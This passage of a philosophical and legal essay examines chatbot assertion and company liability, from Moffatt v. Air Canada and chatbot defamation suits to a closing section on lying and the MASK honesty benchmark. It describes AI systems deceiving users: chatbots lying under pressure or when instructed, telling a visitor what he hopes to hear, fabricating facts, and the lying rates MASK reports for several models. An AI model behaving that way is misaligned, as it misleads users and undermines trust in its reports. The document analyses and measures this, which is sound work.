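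A visitor who is alone with the chatbot has nobody else to share the information with. Stalnaker allows that a speaker can be wrong about what is common ground, so the visitor may be wrong to think that he and the chatbot have settled that the museum is open. In Stalnaker's formal treatment, a possibility is ruled out only if every party thinks the common ground rules it out. The visitor thinks only the two "open" possibilities remain. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it rules nothing out, so all four possibilities remain, and its answer has changed the visitor's plans without adding anything to their common ground.

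The visitor would then be the only one keeping a record of the conversation, but he could still learn something from it. In *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, Caulfield advises users to treat a chatbot's response as a "submission into the common ground" and to press it for evidence. This advice is just as good if the user alone decides what to accept. But he shouldn't count on the chatbot to detect when a later answer conflicts with something he thought they had settled.

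Treating the museum as the other party doesn't obviously help, because if no member of staff reads the conversation, nobody at the museum has any belief about what this visitor accepted. The museum could at most take it for granted that people who use its chatbot will rely on the answers, as it does with people who read the sign on its door. Even that would be difficult if the chatbot told some visitors that the museum was open and others that it was closed.

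## Moffatt v. Air Canada and companies' liability for their own chatbots

Someone misled by a company's chatbot may care more about compensation than about who asserted what. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on such a complaint, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website.

### The bereavement fare

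Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that people who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued.

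In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the airline's website. According to that page, the airline didn't accept requests for the reduced rate after the journey. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying afterwards.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets, at $794.98 for the outbound flight and $845.38 for the return, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the representative also pointed to the link, and the two sides never agreed on a refund.

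Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the argument a remarkable submission. Press reports later attributed the phrase to the airline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill about AI, quotes one of them. But the phrase is Rivers's description of the argument, so Air Canada may never have claimed that its chatbot was a legal person.

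Rivers answered that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller doesn't take reasonable care to make its representations accurate. To succeed, a customer has to prove five things.

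| What the customer must prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | It did, because Air Canada was a service provider dealing with a consumer |
| The company's representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer conflicted with the policy on the linked page |
| The company made it negligently | Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate |
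| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't |
| The reliance led to a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Rivers found Air Canada negligent without mentioning any evidence about how the airline built, tested or monitored the chatbot. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that it hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. A company that could show careful testing and a low error rate might do better.

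Rivers reached all five findings without considering whether a chatbot can assert anything. The second element concerns the *company's* representation, and he found one by treating the chatbot's words as information on the company's website. He could have reached the same result by treating the chatbot like an employee, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers while working.

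His reasoning fits well with the philosophical view that companies make claims through their chatbots, but someone who thinks nobody asserted anything could also accept the result. If a petrol pump shows more litres than it has delivered, the owner has misled the driver, whether or not the number on the display is anyone's assertion. The law can call that number a representation without settling what philosophers mean by "assertion".

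It's also possible that a person wrote the sentence in question. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot displayed an answer that someone at the airline had written in advance, it was closer to a museum's painted board than to a language model that predicts text. Rivers's reasoning covers both, but he may not have been ruling on text that a language model generated.

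He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price of the tickets and what they would have cost at the bereavement rate. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10, both in the airline's favour. By its own figures, the difference should have been $670.88.)

Such an award is meant to put the customer where he would have been without the misrepresentation. In Moffatt's case, this seems to give the same result as making the representation come true. If the chatbot had correctly said that customers must apply before they travel, Moffatt could presumably have done so and paid the lower fare. The results would differ if a chatbot invented a discount the company had never offered. A correct answer would have left the customer with no discount, so he would need to show some other loss, such as having turned down a cheaper flight.

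### How far the ruling reaches

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online body. It handles certain claims of up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and an employee rather than a lawyer represented Air Canada. The tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. Parties can ask a court to review them. The British Columbia Supreme Court's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) illustrates this with another dispute between a passenger and an airline.

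Other judges may still follow the decision if they find it persuasive, but it has only a few sentences on the main point because the airline gave Rivers hardly any argument to answer. A company with better lawyers might concede that it is responsible for its website and dispute whether it was careless, or whether the customer should have relied on the chatbot's answer.

### A ticket from a machine

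Courts dealt with companies that do business through machines long before chatbots existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who drove into an automatic car park in London that had no attendant. A traffic light turned green as he drove up, and a machine issued a ticket. When he came back for his car, he was severely injured in an accident that was half the company's fault.

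The company relied on small print on the ticket, which referred to conditions displayed on the premises. To find them, Thornton would have had to drive in and walk back to a pillar opposite the machine. There he could have read, in the middle of a long clause mostly about damage to cars, that the company wasn't liable for injuries to customers.

Lord Denning, one of the three judges, said that the proprietor of such a machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready for use. The customer accepts by putting in his money or, in this case, driving up to the light. The ticket came too late to change the terms, because the contract already existed. Denning remarked that a customer could swear at the machine, but "it will remain unmoved". The other two judges also ruled for Thornton, but did not decide exactly when he and the company had made their contract.

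On Denning's analysis, the company made Thornton an offer although nobody there knew he had arrived. It didn't matter whether the machine itself could make an offer. However, the terms were the same for every driver, and someone had written them on a notice at the entrance. An English case from 2007 went further. Insurers used software that calculated a quote from a customer's details and issued the policy automatically. The court held that an insurer was bound by such a policy even if it didn't know the policy existed, because it had chosen to make contracts this way and had set the software's criteria.

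### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Automated dealings are harder to analyse when a legal rule depends on what a party *knew*. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which discusses both English cases, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a party knew when two sets of programs had traded with each other overnight.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to keep the exchange supplied with orders. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, and the program stopped supplying orders. A trading firm, B2C2, used software that fell back on a preset price when too few orders were available. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set that price at ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Meanwhile, the exchange's system wrongly calculated that two customers were about to default on loans, and automatically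 bought ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold them about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep his software running and to protect his firm in unusual conditions. They also thought the buyers were mistaken about how well the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades. The majority therefore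 upheld the contracts.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded if he had known what was happening. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

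The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the judges could work back from the price to Boonen's reasons for choosing it. Judges can't do this in the same way with a chatbot that samples its words. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

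A customer in Moffatt's position can mostly ignore this problem, because negligence depends on how careful the company was, not on whether anyone knew the answer was false. The problem could arise if a museum's chatbot sold an annual membership for one cent. If the buyer was a person who realised the price was a mistake, a court could consider what he knew. The museum might still have to show that it was mistaken about the price itself and not just about how well its chatbot worked. If the buyer left the purchase to an AI agent, nobody on either side might have thought about the price.

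### California bars one defence

In October 2025 California enacted a law against the kind of defence that Rivers had attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation.

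The California Senate Judiciary Committee used Moffatt's case as its example of the defence, though it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The law may therefore have changed little in practice. The industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence of who or what had caused the harm. The final text expressly allows such evidence. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case.

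A museum in California therefore can't escape liability by arguing that its chatbot made up the opening hours on its own, but it can still make the similar argument that it took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen the error. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers and deployers don't foresee, which makes it harder for courts to apply the usual ideas of foreseeability and blame. But chatbots are now so well known for inventing facts that a museum would struggle to call this error unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that the model's developer shares the blame.

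The law doesn't settle who, if anyone, makes a claim when a chatbot answers. Someone who thinks chatbots are speakers in the full sense could still support holding companies liable for what their chatbots say, just as one can hold an employer liable for an employee's words without denying that the employee spoke.

### When a disclaimer works

A company can use a disclaimer to argue either that the customer agreed to a contract limiting the company's liability, or that a customer who had seen the warning shouldn't have relied on the answer. Air Canada tried the first argument with its tariff, the document that sets out its terms of carriage, but failed because it never gave the tribunal the relevant part. It tried the second with its argument about the link.

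A disclaimer can protect the person who gives careless advice from liability. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a leading English case from 1963, an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords held that someone who gives careless advice can be liable to a person who relies on it, but the bank escaped liability because it gave its reference "without responsibility". The agency was a business that had asked for a free opinion, and the disclaimer came with the opinion.

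The warning in Thornton's case came too late, and it was vague, since a driver who reads that "conditions" apply will probably expect rules about where to park. Denning thought the more a condition takes away, the more a company must do to draw attention to it. For one as sweeping as this, he suggested "red ink with a red hand pointing to it". Quoine had a similar problem. Four weeks before the disputed trades, it posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that nothing in its terms allowed it to cancel them.

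These were disputes about contract terms, and a court may ask less of a notice that only tells people how far to trust an answer. Timing and clarity should still matter. Suppose a museum puts one of these notices beside its chat window:

- "By using this chat, you accept our terms."
- "This assistant can make mistakes."
- "This assistant sometimes gets our opening hours wrong. Please check the calendar before you travel."

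The first notice is close to the small print on Thornton's ticket. The second is useful to the visitor, but he may reasonably assume that a museum's chatbot will at least give the right opening hours. If he ignores the third and loses a day, he will find it hard to argue that he relied on the chatbot reasonably. Air Canada's link did much less than the third notice. As far as the decision records, Air Canada did not tell Moffatt that the linked page might contradict the chatbot, so the page looked like a source of further details.

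The chatbot's own answer can also weaken a warning. If it writes "Yes, we're open on Monday, so book your train now!", the museum has little ground to object when the visitor books. A museum can similarly weaken its warning by closing its telephone line and sending all enquiries to the chatbot, because it is then asking people to rely on answers it tells them not to rely on. Courts may also refuse to enforce an unreasonable term, a possibility Denning mentioned but didn't need to consider.

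### The visitor's train fare

Suppose the visitor who used the museum's chatbot spent $60 on a train ticket and found the museum closed. Under the same five tests, a court would probably find that the museum owed him a duty of care if it charges for entry. He hadn't yet bought a museum ticket when he asked the chatbot, but Moffatt hadn't booked his flight when he asked either. The duty is less certain if entry is free, because Rivers based it on a commercial relationship.

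The answer was plainly untrue, so the case would depend largely on whether the museum had been careless. If the chatbot copied an outdated page, the museum had failed to update its own website. If it guessed, the museum had let it answer questions about opening hours without making sure it had them. Ten test questions would almost certainly have exposed a chatbot that says "open" 70 percent of the time. But suppose the museum had supplied the right hours and the chatbot got them wrong only once in a thousand answers. Ten test questions would then have had only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the error, and the museum would have a much better defence, even though this visitor saw the same sentence.

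He would also have to prove what the chatbot told him. Moffatt had a screenshot. Without one, the visitor would need the museum's log of the conversation, because the chatbot might answer "closed" if he asked again.

If he won, he could expect to get back the $60, since he wouldn't have travelled if he had known that the museum was closed. He would get nothing for the fare if he had been coming to town anyway to see his sister. The visitor who asked a general-purpose assistant would have to claim against its developer, which never offered to sell him a visit to the museum.

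## Defamation and free-speech cases on general-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose assistant can also harm people who have never used it. Suppose it falsely tells a visitor that the museum's director once went to prison for selling stolen paintings. The director could lose her job, and she might sue the developer for defamation, which is roughly the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

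In a defamation case, a court may have to decide whether a reasonable reader would take the words as a statement of fact. A novelist can usually portray a museum director as a thief because readers know they are reading a novel. The court may also have to decide whether the statement is the defendant's. These questions resemble the philosophical questions of whether an utterance is an assertion and who made it. But the legal test starts from the reader, whereas most theories of assertion start from the speaker. For example, a reader can reasonably take a thermometer's display as fact even if nobody asserts it.

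### The journalist and the warnings

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes a suit by Mark Walters, an American radio host, as apparently the first defamation lawsuit about a chatbot. In a 2025 brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia, Walters said that a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

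Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. She relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Walters also failed to show that Riehl believed the output.

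A warning normally affects how far people trust a claim, not whether it is a claim, as with the clerk who tells a visitor to check the sign. The finding is easier to defend if it is only about Riehl, a journalist who had received several warnings from ChatGPT while working. We could then conclude little from it about a reader who saw the same sentence without warnings. Riehl's disbelief also doesn't show that nobody asserted anything, since people often disbelieve assertions.

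Walters was a public figure, so he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. Cason answered that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received "would probably be false" (quoted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a 2026 Delaware Superior Court ruling in a similar case).

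This is a demanding test for claims about chatbots. Suppose that 5 percent of an assistant's answers about people are false. Its developer knows that the assistant will produce many falsehoods, but can still expect any particular answer to be true unless it has reason to doubt that one. A developer could therefore meet the test by making an assistant that is right most of the time, even if its false answers hurt many people.

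Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says Walters couldn't prove even negligence or recover any damages. None of these grounds required Cason to decide whose statement the output was.

### Grok's list of state-funded organisations

Four months later a German court ruled against xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. On 6 August 2025 Grok had replied to a user on the social network X from its own account, @grok, with a list of German organisations described as relying heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that it got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

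On 23 September 2025, Hamburg's regional court ordered the account's operator to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). The published order omits the company's name, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies it as xAI. The court treated the claim as false because the company had a chance to show that it was true and offered nothing.

The judges saw no reason to think that users discount the account's posts just because an AI writes them. They said users give the posts particular weight because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. Both this court and Cason therefore looked at what a chatbot tells users about its reliability, which developers can influence a good deal.

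The court held that xAI was responsible for the post because it had at any rate "made it its own" (*sich zu eigen gemacht*) by presenting it on the account. German courts developed this doctrine for websites that display other people's content. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a passage quoted by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, says that someone makes such content their own if they have visibly taken responsibility for it. Judges decide this from the standpoint of a sensible average user, considering all the circumstances, and they should be cautious about finding that someone has done so.

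The doctrine has a lot in common with the view that companies make claims through their chatbots. It depends on how the company presents the words to the public, not on whether anyone at xAI believed or read them. But it fits Grok's post awkwardly, because a website that adopts a visitor's comment takes over a statement somebody has already made, and no other person had made the statement in Grok's post. By saying "at any rate", the Hamburg court left open whether the post had been xAI's own statement from the start.

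The conflict with the Georgia ruling is smaller than it may seem. Grok's post was public and appeared under the chatbot's own name, whereas ChatGPT had given a private answer to one journalist. Campact wanted an order to stop the claim, for which German law doesn't require fault, while Walters had to prove what OpenAI knew. The Hamburg court also granted only interim relief, without an oral hearing, and wrote just two sentences on whose statement the post was.

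### Google's search summaries

The Munich court considered that question in much more detail in May 2026. Two related publishers complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. When someone entered the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's own software suggested, the overview began with "Yes". It stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices and connected it with companies accused of luring people into unwanted subscriptions.

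Google replied that these weren't its claims, that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and that users could see this from the links. The judges disagreed because the overview gave an answer in new wording, arranged the material under its own headings and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first cited source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. The judges concluded that the overview was Google's own statement because Google offers the AI to users and only Google can influence its algorithms.

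These facts clearly show that the statement didn't come from the linked websites. They are weaker evidence that Google asserted it, because ruling out the websites implicates Google only if someone asserted the statement at all.

Google also argued that users know they have to check AI answers. The judges replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. Magazines, for example, can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page to check it. Cason had given warnings far more weight, but in that case ChatGPT had shown them to Riehl.

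Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which relays a report by Reuters.

A similar American case has moved more slowly. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, noticed that customers were cancelling their contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that these customers had read in Google's results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. After trying Google's correction tools without success, the company and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) says the plaintiffs blame both the AI overview and Google's autocomplete suggestions, and put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts.

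The case doesn't seem to have produced a ruling or a settlement yet. If the company can prove that customers cancelled contracts because of what they read, it will have evidence that Walters lacked, since those customers plainly took the statement as fact. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) describes a similar suit by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who alleges that a Google summary falsely called him a sex offender and cost him a concert.

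### Robby Starbuck's lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has sued two AI developers. In April 2025 he sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, so no court decided whether Meta had defamed him. Starbuck went on to advise Meta on bias in AI.

He sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from roughly the previous ten weeks. They included allegations of sexual assault, criminal convictions and a shooting, all of which he says the AI invented. Google hasn't argued that any of them are true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She found only that he might be able to prove defamation, not that Google had defamed him. Google had agreed to assume, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so she didn't have to decide that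 question.

Google relied on Walters's case and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet established what any user had seen. Adams added that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from the Georgia case, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

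Starbuck must also prove actual malice, which depends on a person's state of mind. The Delaware Superior Court explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the knowledge must be "brought home" to the people in it who were responsible for the publication. It isn't enough that Google as a whole had the relevant information. So a court could accept that an output was Google's statement and still reject the claim because no individual there knew or suspected it was false.

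Starbuck may be able to overcome this problem because he complained before any of the 22 outputs appeared. He says that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He couldn't have identified sentences the model hadn't yet produced, but he could have warned Google that the model kept making a certain claim. Four of the 22 outputs, on four different days, repeated that Starbuck had been involved in the Capitol riot. A developer that knows about such a pattern has reason to expect the model's next answer on the subject to be false. Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had such a reason. But nobody has yet established what was in Starbuck's letters or whether the right people read them.

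The museum's director would therefore be wise to write to the developer as soon as she hears about the made-up conviction, and to specify exactly what the assistant's output says about it.

As part of his evidence, Starbuck says the AI told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the AI after complaining that it constantly lied about him. Adams called the theory that the AI could understand its own design and had reported it accurately "sensational," but she declined to disregard it before seeing any evidence (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

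Google's objection isn't decisive, since a habitual liar can still confess, but a liar who confesses normally knows what he did, whereas a chatbot can produce an exact figure without access to any count of users. ChatGPT similarly gave Amanda Guinzburg a false account of which essays it had read. The supposed confession is weak evidence unless Google's records confirm it. It may also be inadmissible at trial, although the federal hearsay rule covers only statements made by people.

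### Whether chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits when courts can punish speech, which gives developers a different reason to care whether their chatbots' words count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. He had been using a chatbot modelled on a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among her claims.

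The company argued that the First Amendment barred all of the claims. It compared its chatbots to characters in video games, a medium courts already protect. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role-Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* explains that the company could point to many rulings dismissing negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech.

Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando rejected the argument in May 2025. She asked how chatbots are like the media that courts protect and, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, wrote that the defendants hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again. Before the parties settled, the free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of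 applying the First Amendment to new media.

A product liability claim doesn't require a speaker. A cookbook printed in poisonous ink is defective whatever its contents. If a recipe recommends a poisonous mushroom, the complaint is about the book's content, and free speech becomes relevant. A chatbot can give rise to both kinds of complaint. An app that lets children talk to it all night without a break might have a faulty design, whereas a complaint about one harmful reply is about content. But the developer also designs the process that produces the replies, so design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a book.

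Conway was deciding whether the company had justified a constitutional defence, so her refusal to call the output speech doesn't show that chatbots can't assert. Calling it speech wouldn't have shown that anyone had asserted it, either. The First Amendment also protects novels and songs, and a person who writes lines for a *Game of Thrones* character isn't asserting them.

### Claiming the words and disowning them

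Character Technologies wanted its chatbot's output to count as speech, while Google told the Munich court that its AI's overviews weren't Google's claims. A single developer could easily want to make both arguments, telling one court that restricting its assistant censors the company's expression and another that the assistant's statements aren't the company's.

A speaker or distributor can reasonably claim free-speech protection for a text while denying liability for its errors. A newspaper can say that an article is its own speech and that it had no reason to think the article false, and OpenAI could take that position about Walters. A bookshop can defend its right to sell a book without vouching for its contents. However, the bookshop can point to an author who is responsible for the book, and a developer usually can't do the same for a chatbot's output. It is hard to see how a developer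 could claim a sentence as its own expression to resist government restriction, then deny that it is anyone's statement when it turns out to be false.

The Free Speech Center reports that Conway instead let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". A right to receive text doesn't obviously require anybody to have asserted it, since people can have an interest in reading words that no one meant. The company can then oppose restrictions without claiming the words as its own. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman isn't sure what First Amendment interest the defendants themselves have if they aren't claiming to be the publishers.

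The incentives can be reversed for people who sue developers. Starbuck needs the output to be Google's statement, whereas the mother in Orlando benefited if the output wasn't speech. Each needed to win only one case, so neither had to reconcile the two positions.

### Attribution as a matter of policy

The Munich judges held Google fully responsible for the overview partly because they thought anything less would leave a gap in the protection of people's reputations. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the statement, and Google would otherwise have to act only on obvious violations, so the publishers might have nobody to sue. That is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it isn't evidence that Google asserted anything. California's AB 316 likewise stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it doesn't specify who spoke.

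In the same judgment, the judges classified the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But they gave Google's freedom of opinion little weight, partly because an algorithm produced the sentence and it didn't express a conviction that any person had reached. On a theory that defines assertion as the expression of a belief, this would be a reason to deny that Google had asserted the sentence at all. The judges could still call it Google's own statement for the purpose of deciding who must stop it from appearing.

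Court rulings may matter more on theories that treat assertion as a social status, or on Ludwig's account of spokespersons, which depends on what people accept. If courts regularly held companies responsible for their chatbots' posts, companies would stand behind the posts or clearly mark them as unreliable, and readers would come to expect this. A post from an account like @grok might eventually count as the company's claim, as a press release does. The law would then have helped to create the practice, as it did with powers of attorney. Rulings couldn't give the chatbot a belief or an intention, so they wouldn't change whether the chatbot itself asserts anything on theories that require the speaker to have one.

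## Who can lie and who must answer for falsehoods on each view

A court can make a company pay for its chatbot's false answer without finding that anyone lied. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. Some philosophers don't require an intent to deceive, and others add that the statement must be false. Whether a chatbot's false answer is a lie therefore depends on who asserted it and what that party believed and intended.

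### Three false answers about Mondays

Suppose that a museum is closed on Mondays and its chatbot tells a visitor that it is open. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Honest error: the chatbot has no information about Mondays and guesses.
- Instruction: the museum wants to sell more non-refundable tickets. Its standing instructions mention that it is closed on Mondays but tell the chatbot to say "open".
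- Contradiction: the chatbot has the right hours and answers "closed" whenever someone simply asks. This visitor writes that he has already bought his train ticket and couldn't bear bad news, and it answers "open".

| View | Honest error | Instruction | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asserts | No lie, because the chatbot doesn't believe "closed". It owes a correction, because the claim is its own | The chatbot lies if it means to deceive. It and the museum both owe a correction, like a clerk and the manager who told her to lie | The chatbot lies if "closed" is what it believes and it means to deceive. It owes a correction |
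| The chatbot partly asserts | No lie. The chatbot owes a correction at most in part | At most partly a lie by the chatbot. The museum owes a correction, because it planned the deception | At most partly a lie. The chatbot owes a correction at most in part |
| The museum asserts | No lie, because nobody meant to deceive. The museum owes a correction | The museum lies and owes a correction | No lie, because nobody at the museum meant to deceive. The museum owes a correction |
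| Nobody asserts | No lie and no claim to take back, though the museum should fix a misleading display | No lie, but the museum deceives the visitor and owes him the truth | The same as for an honest error |

The second row extends Williams and Bayne's comparison with toddlers to lying.

The museum's staff know that it is closed. So if the museum is the one asserting, it claims something it believes to be false, even when the chatbot is only guessing. The only reason this isn't a lie is that nobody meant to deceive the visitor. On a definition of lying that doesn't require an intent to deceive, the museum would lie every time its chatbot guessed wrong, which seems too harsh.

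The museum is to blame for the instruction on all four views, but the views differ on what it did. If nobody asserts anything, the museum deceives without lying, like a shopkeeper who turns back the clock so that his customers stay longer. The chatbot's part depends on what the museum told it. If the instructions had falsely listed the museum as open on Mondays, the chatbot would be like a clerk with a forged timetable, and only the museum could be lying.

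The views differ most over the contradiction. If the museum makes the assertion, the chatbot's beliefs don't matter, just as Ludwig thinks the private beliefs of Nixon's spokesman didn't matter. The answer can be a lie only if the chatbot itself asserts it, at least in part.

With a general-purpose assistant, the developer takes the museum's place, provided that it has vouched for the answer at all.

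"Honest error" may also be too generous a description of a guess. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to language models. Bullshit is speech that is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In DeVilling's example, a user asked a model for the time in Tokyo. It answered "3:47 PM", then admitted when challenged that it had no access to the current time.

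DeVilling puts the blame on training with human ratings. He goes too far in saying that truth plays no part in this training, since raters can also reward correct answers. But he is right that even a well-calibrated model misleads people if it states every answer as plain fact, because the wording omits the model's uncertainty.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 models for the kind of contradiction in the third museum case. They wrote about 1,500 scenarios and used them as follows:

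1. They gave the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation with an incentive to say something false, such as a press statement that would look better without the facts.
2. They asked neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts they added two related questions. If the answers didn't agree, they counted the model as having no belief.
3. Another model worked out which answer each reply gave. If the reply under pressure conflicted with the neutral answers, they counted it as a lie.

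A model that is wrong about a fact and repeats the mistake under pressure counts as honest, because the test doesn't require the neutral answer to be true. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy separately. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated result 86.4 percent of the time. The table shows four of the models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lied at least once in ten tries | Accuracy |
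|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

The main honesty score in *The MASK Benchmark* is the share of cases in which a model doesn't lie. The tiny Llama model scores 86.9 percent and Claude 73.4 percent, although the Llama model was honest far less often. It mostly evaded the question or had no consistent belief. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that evasion is neither lying nor honesty. If we count only cases in which a model either lied or was honest, Claude was honest 64 percent of the time, the Llama model 51 percent and Grok 18 percent.

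Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. They were less honest on the main score, though the researchers said they weren't confident in this decline because it was weaker under other scoring methods.

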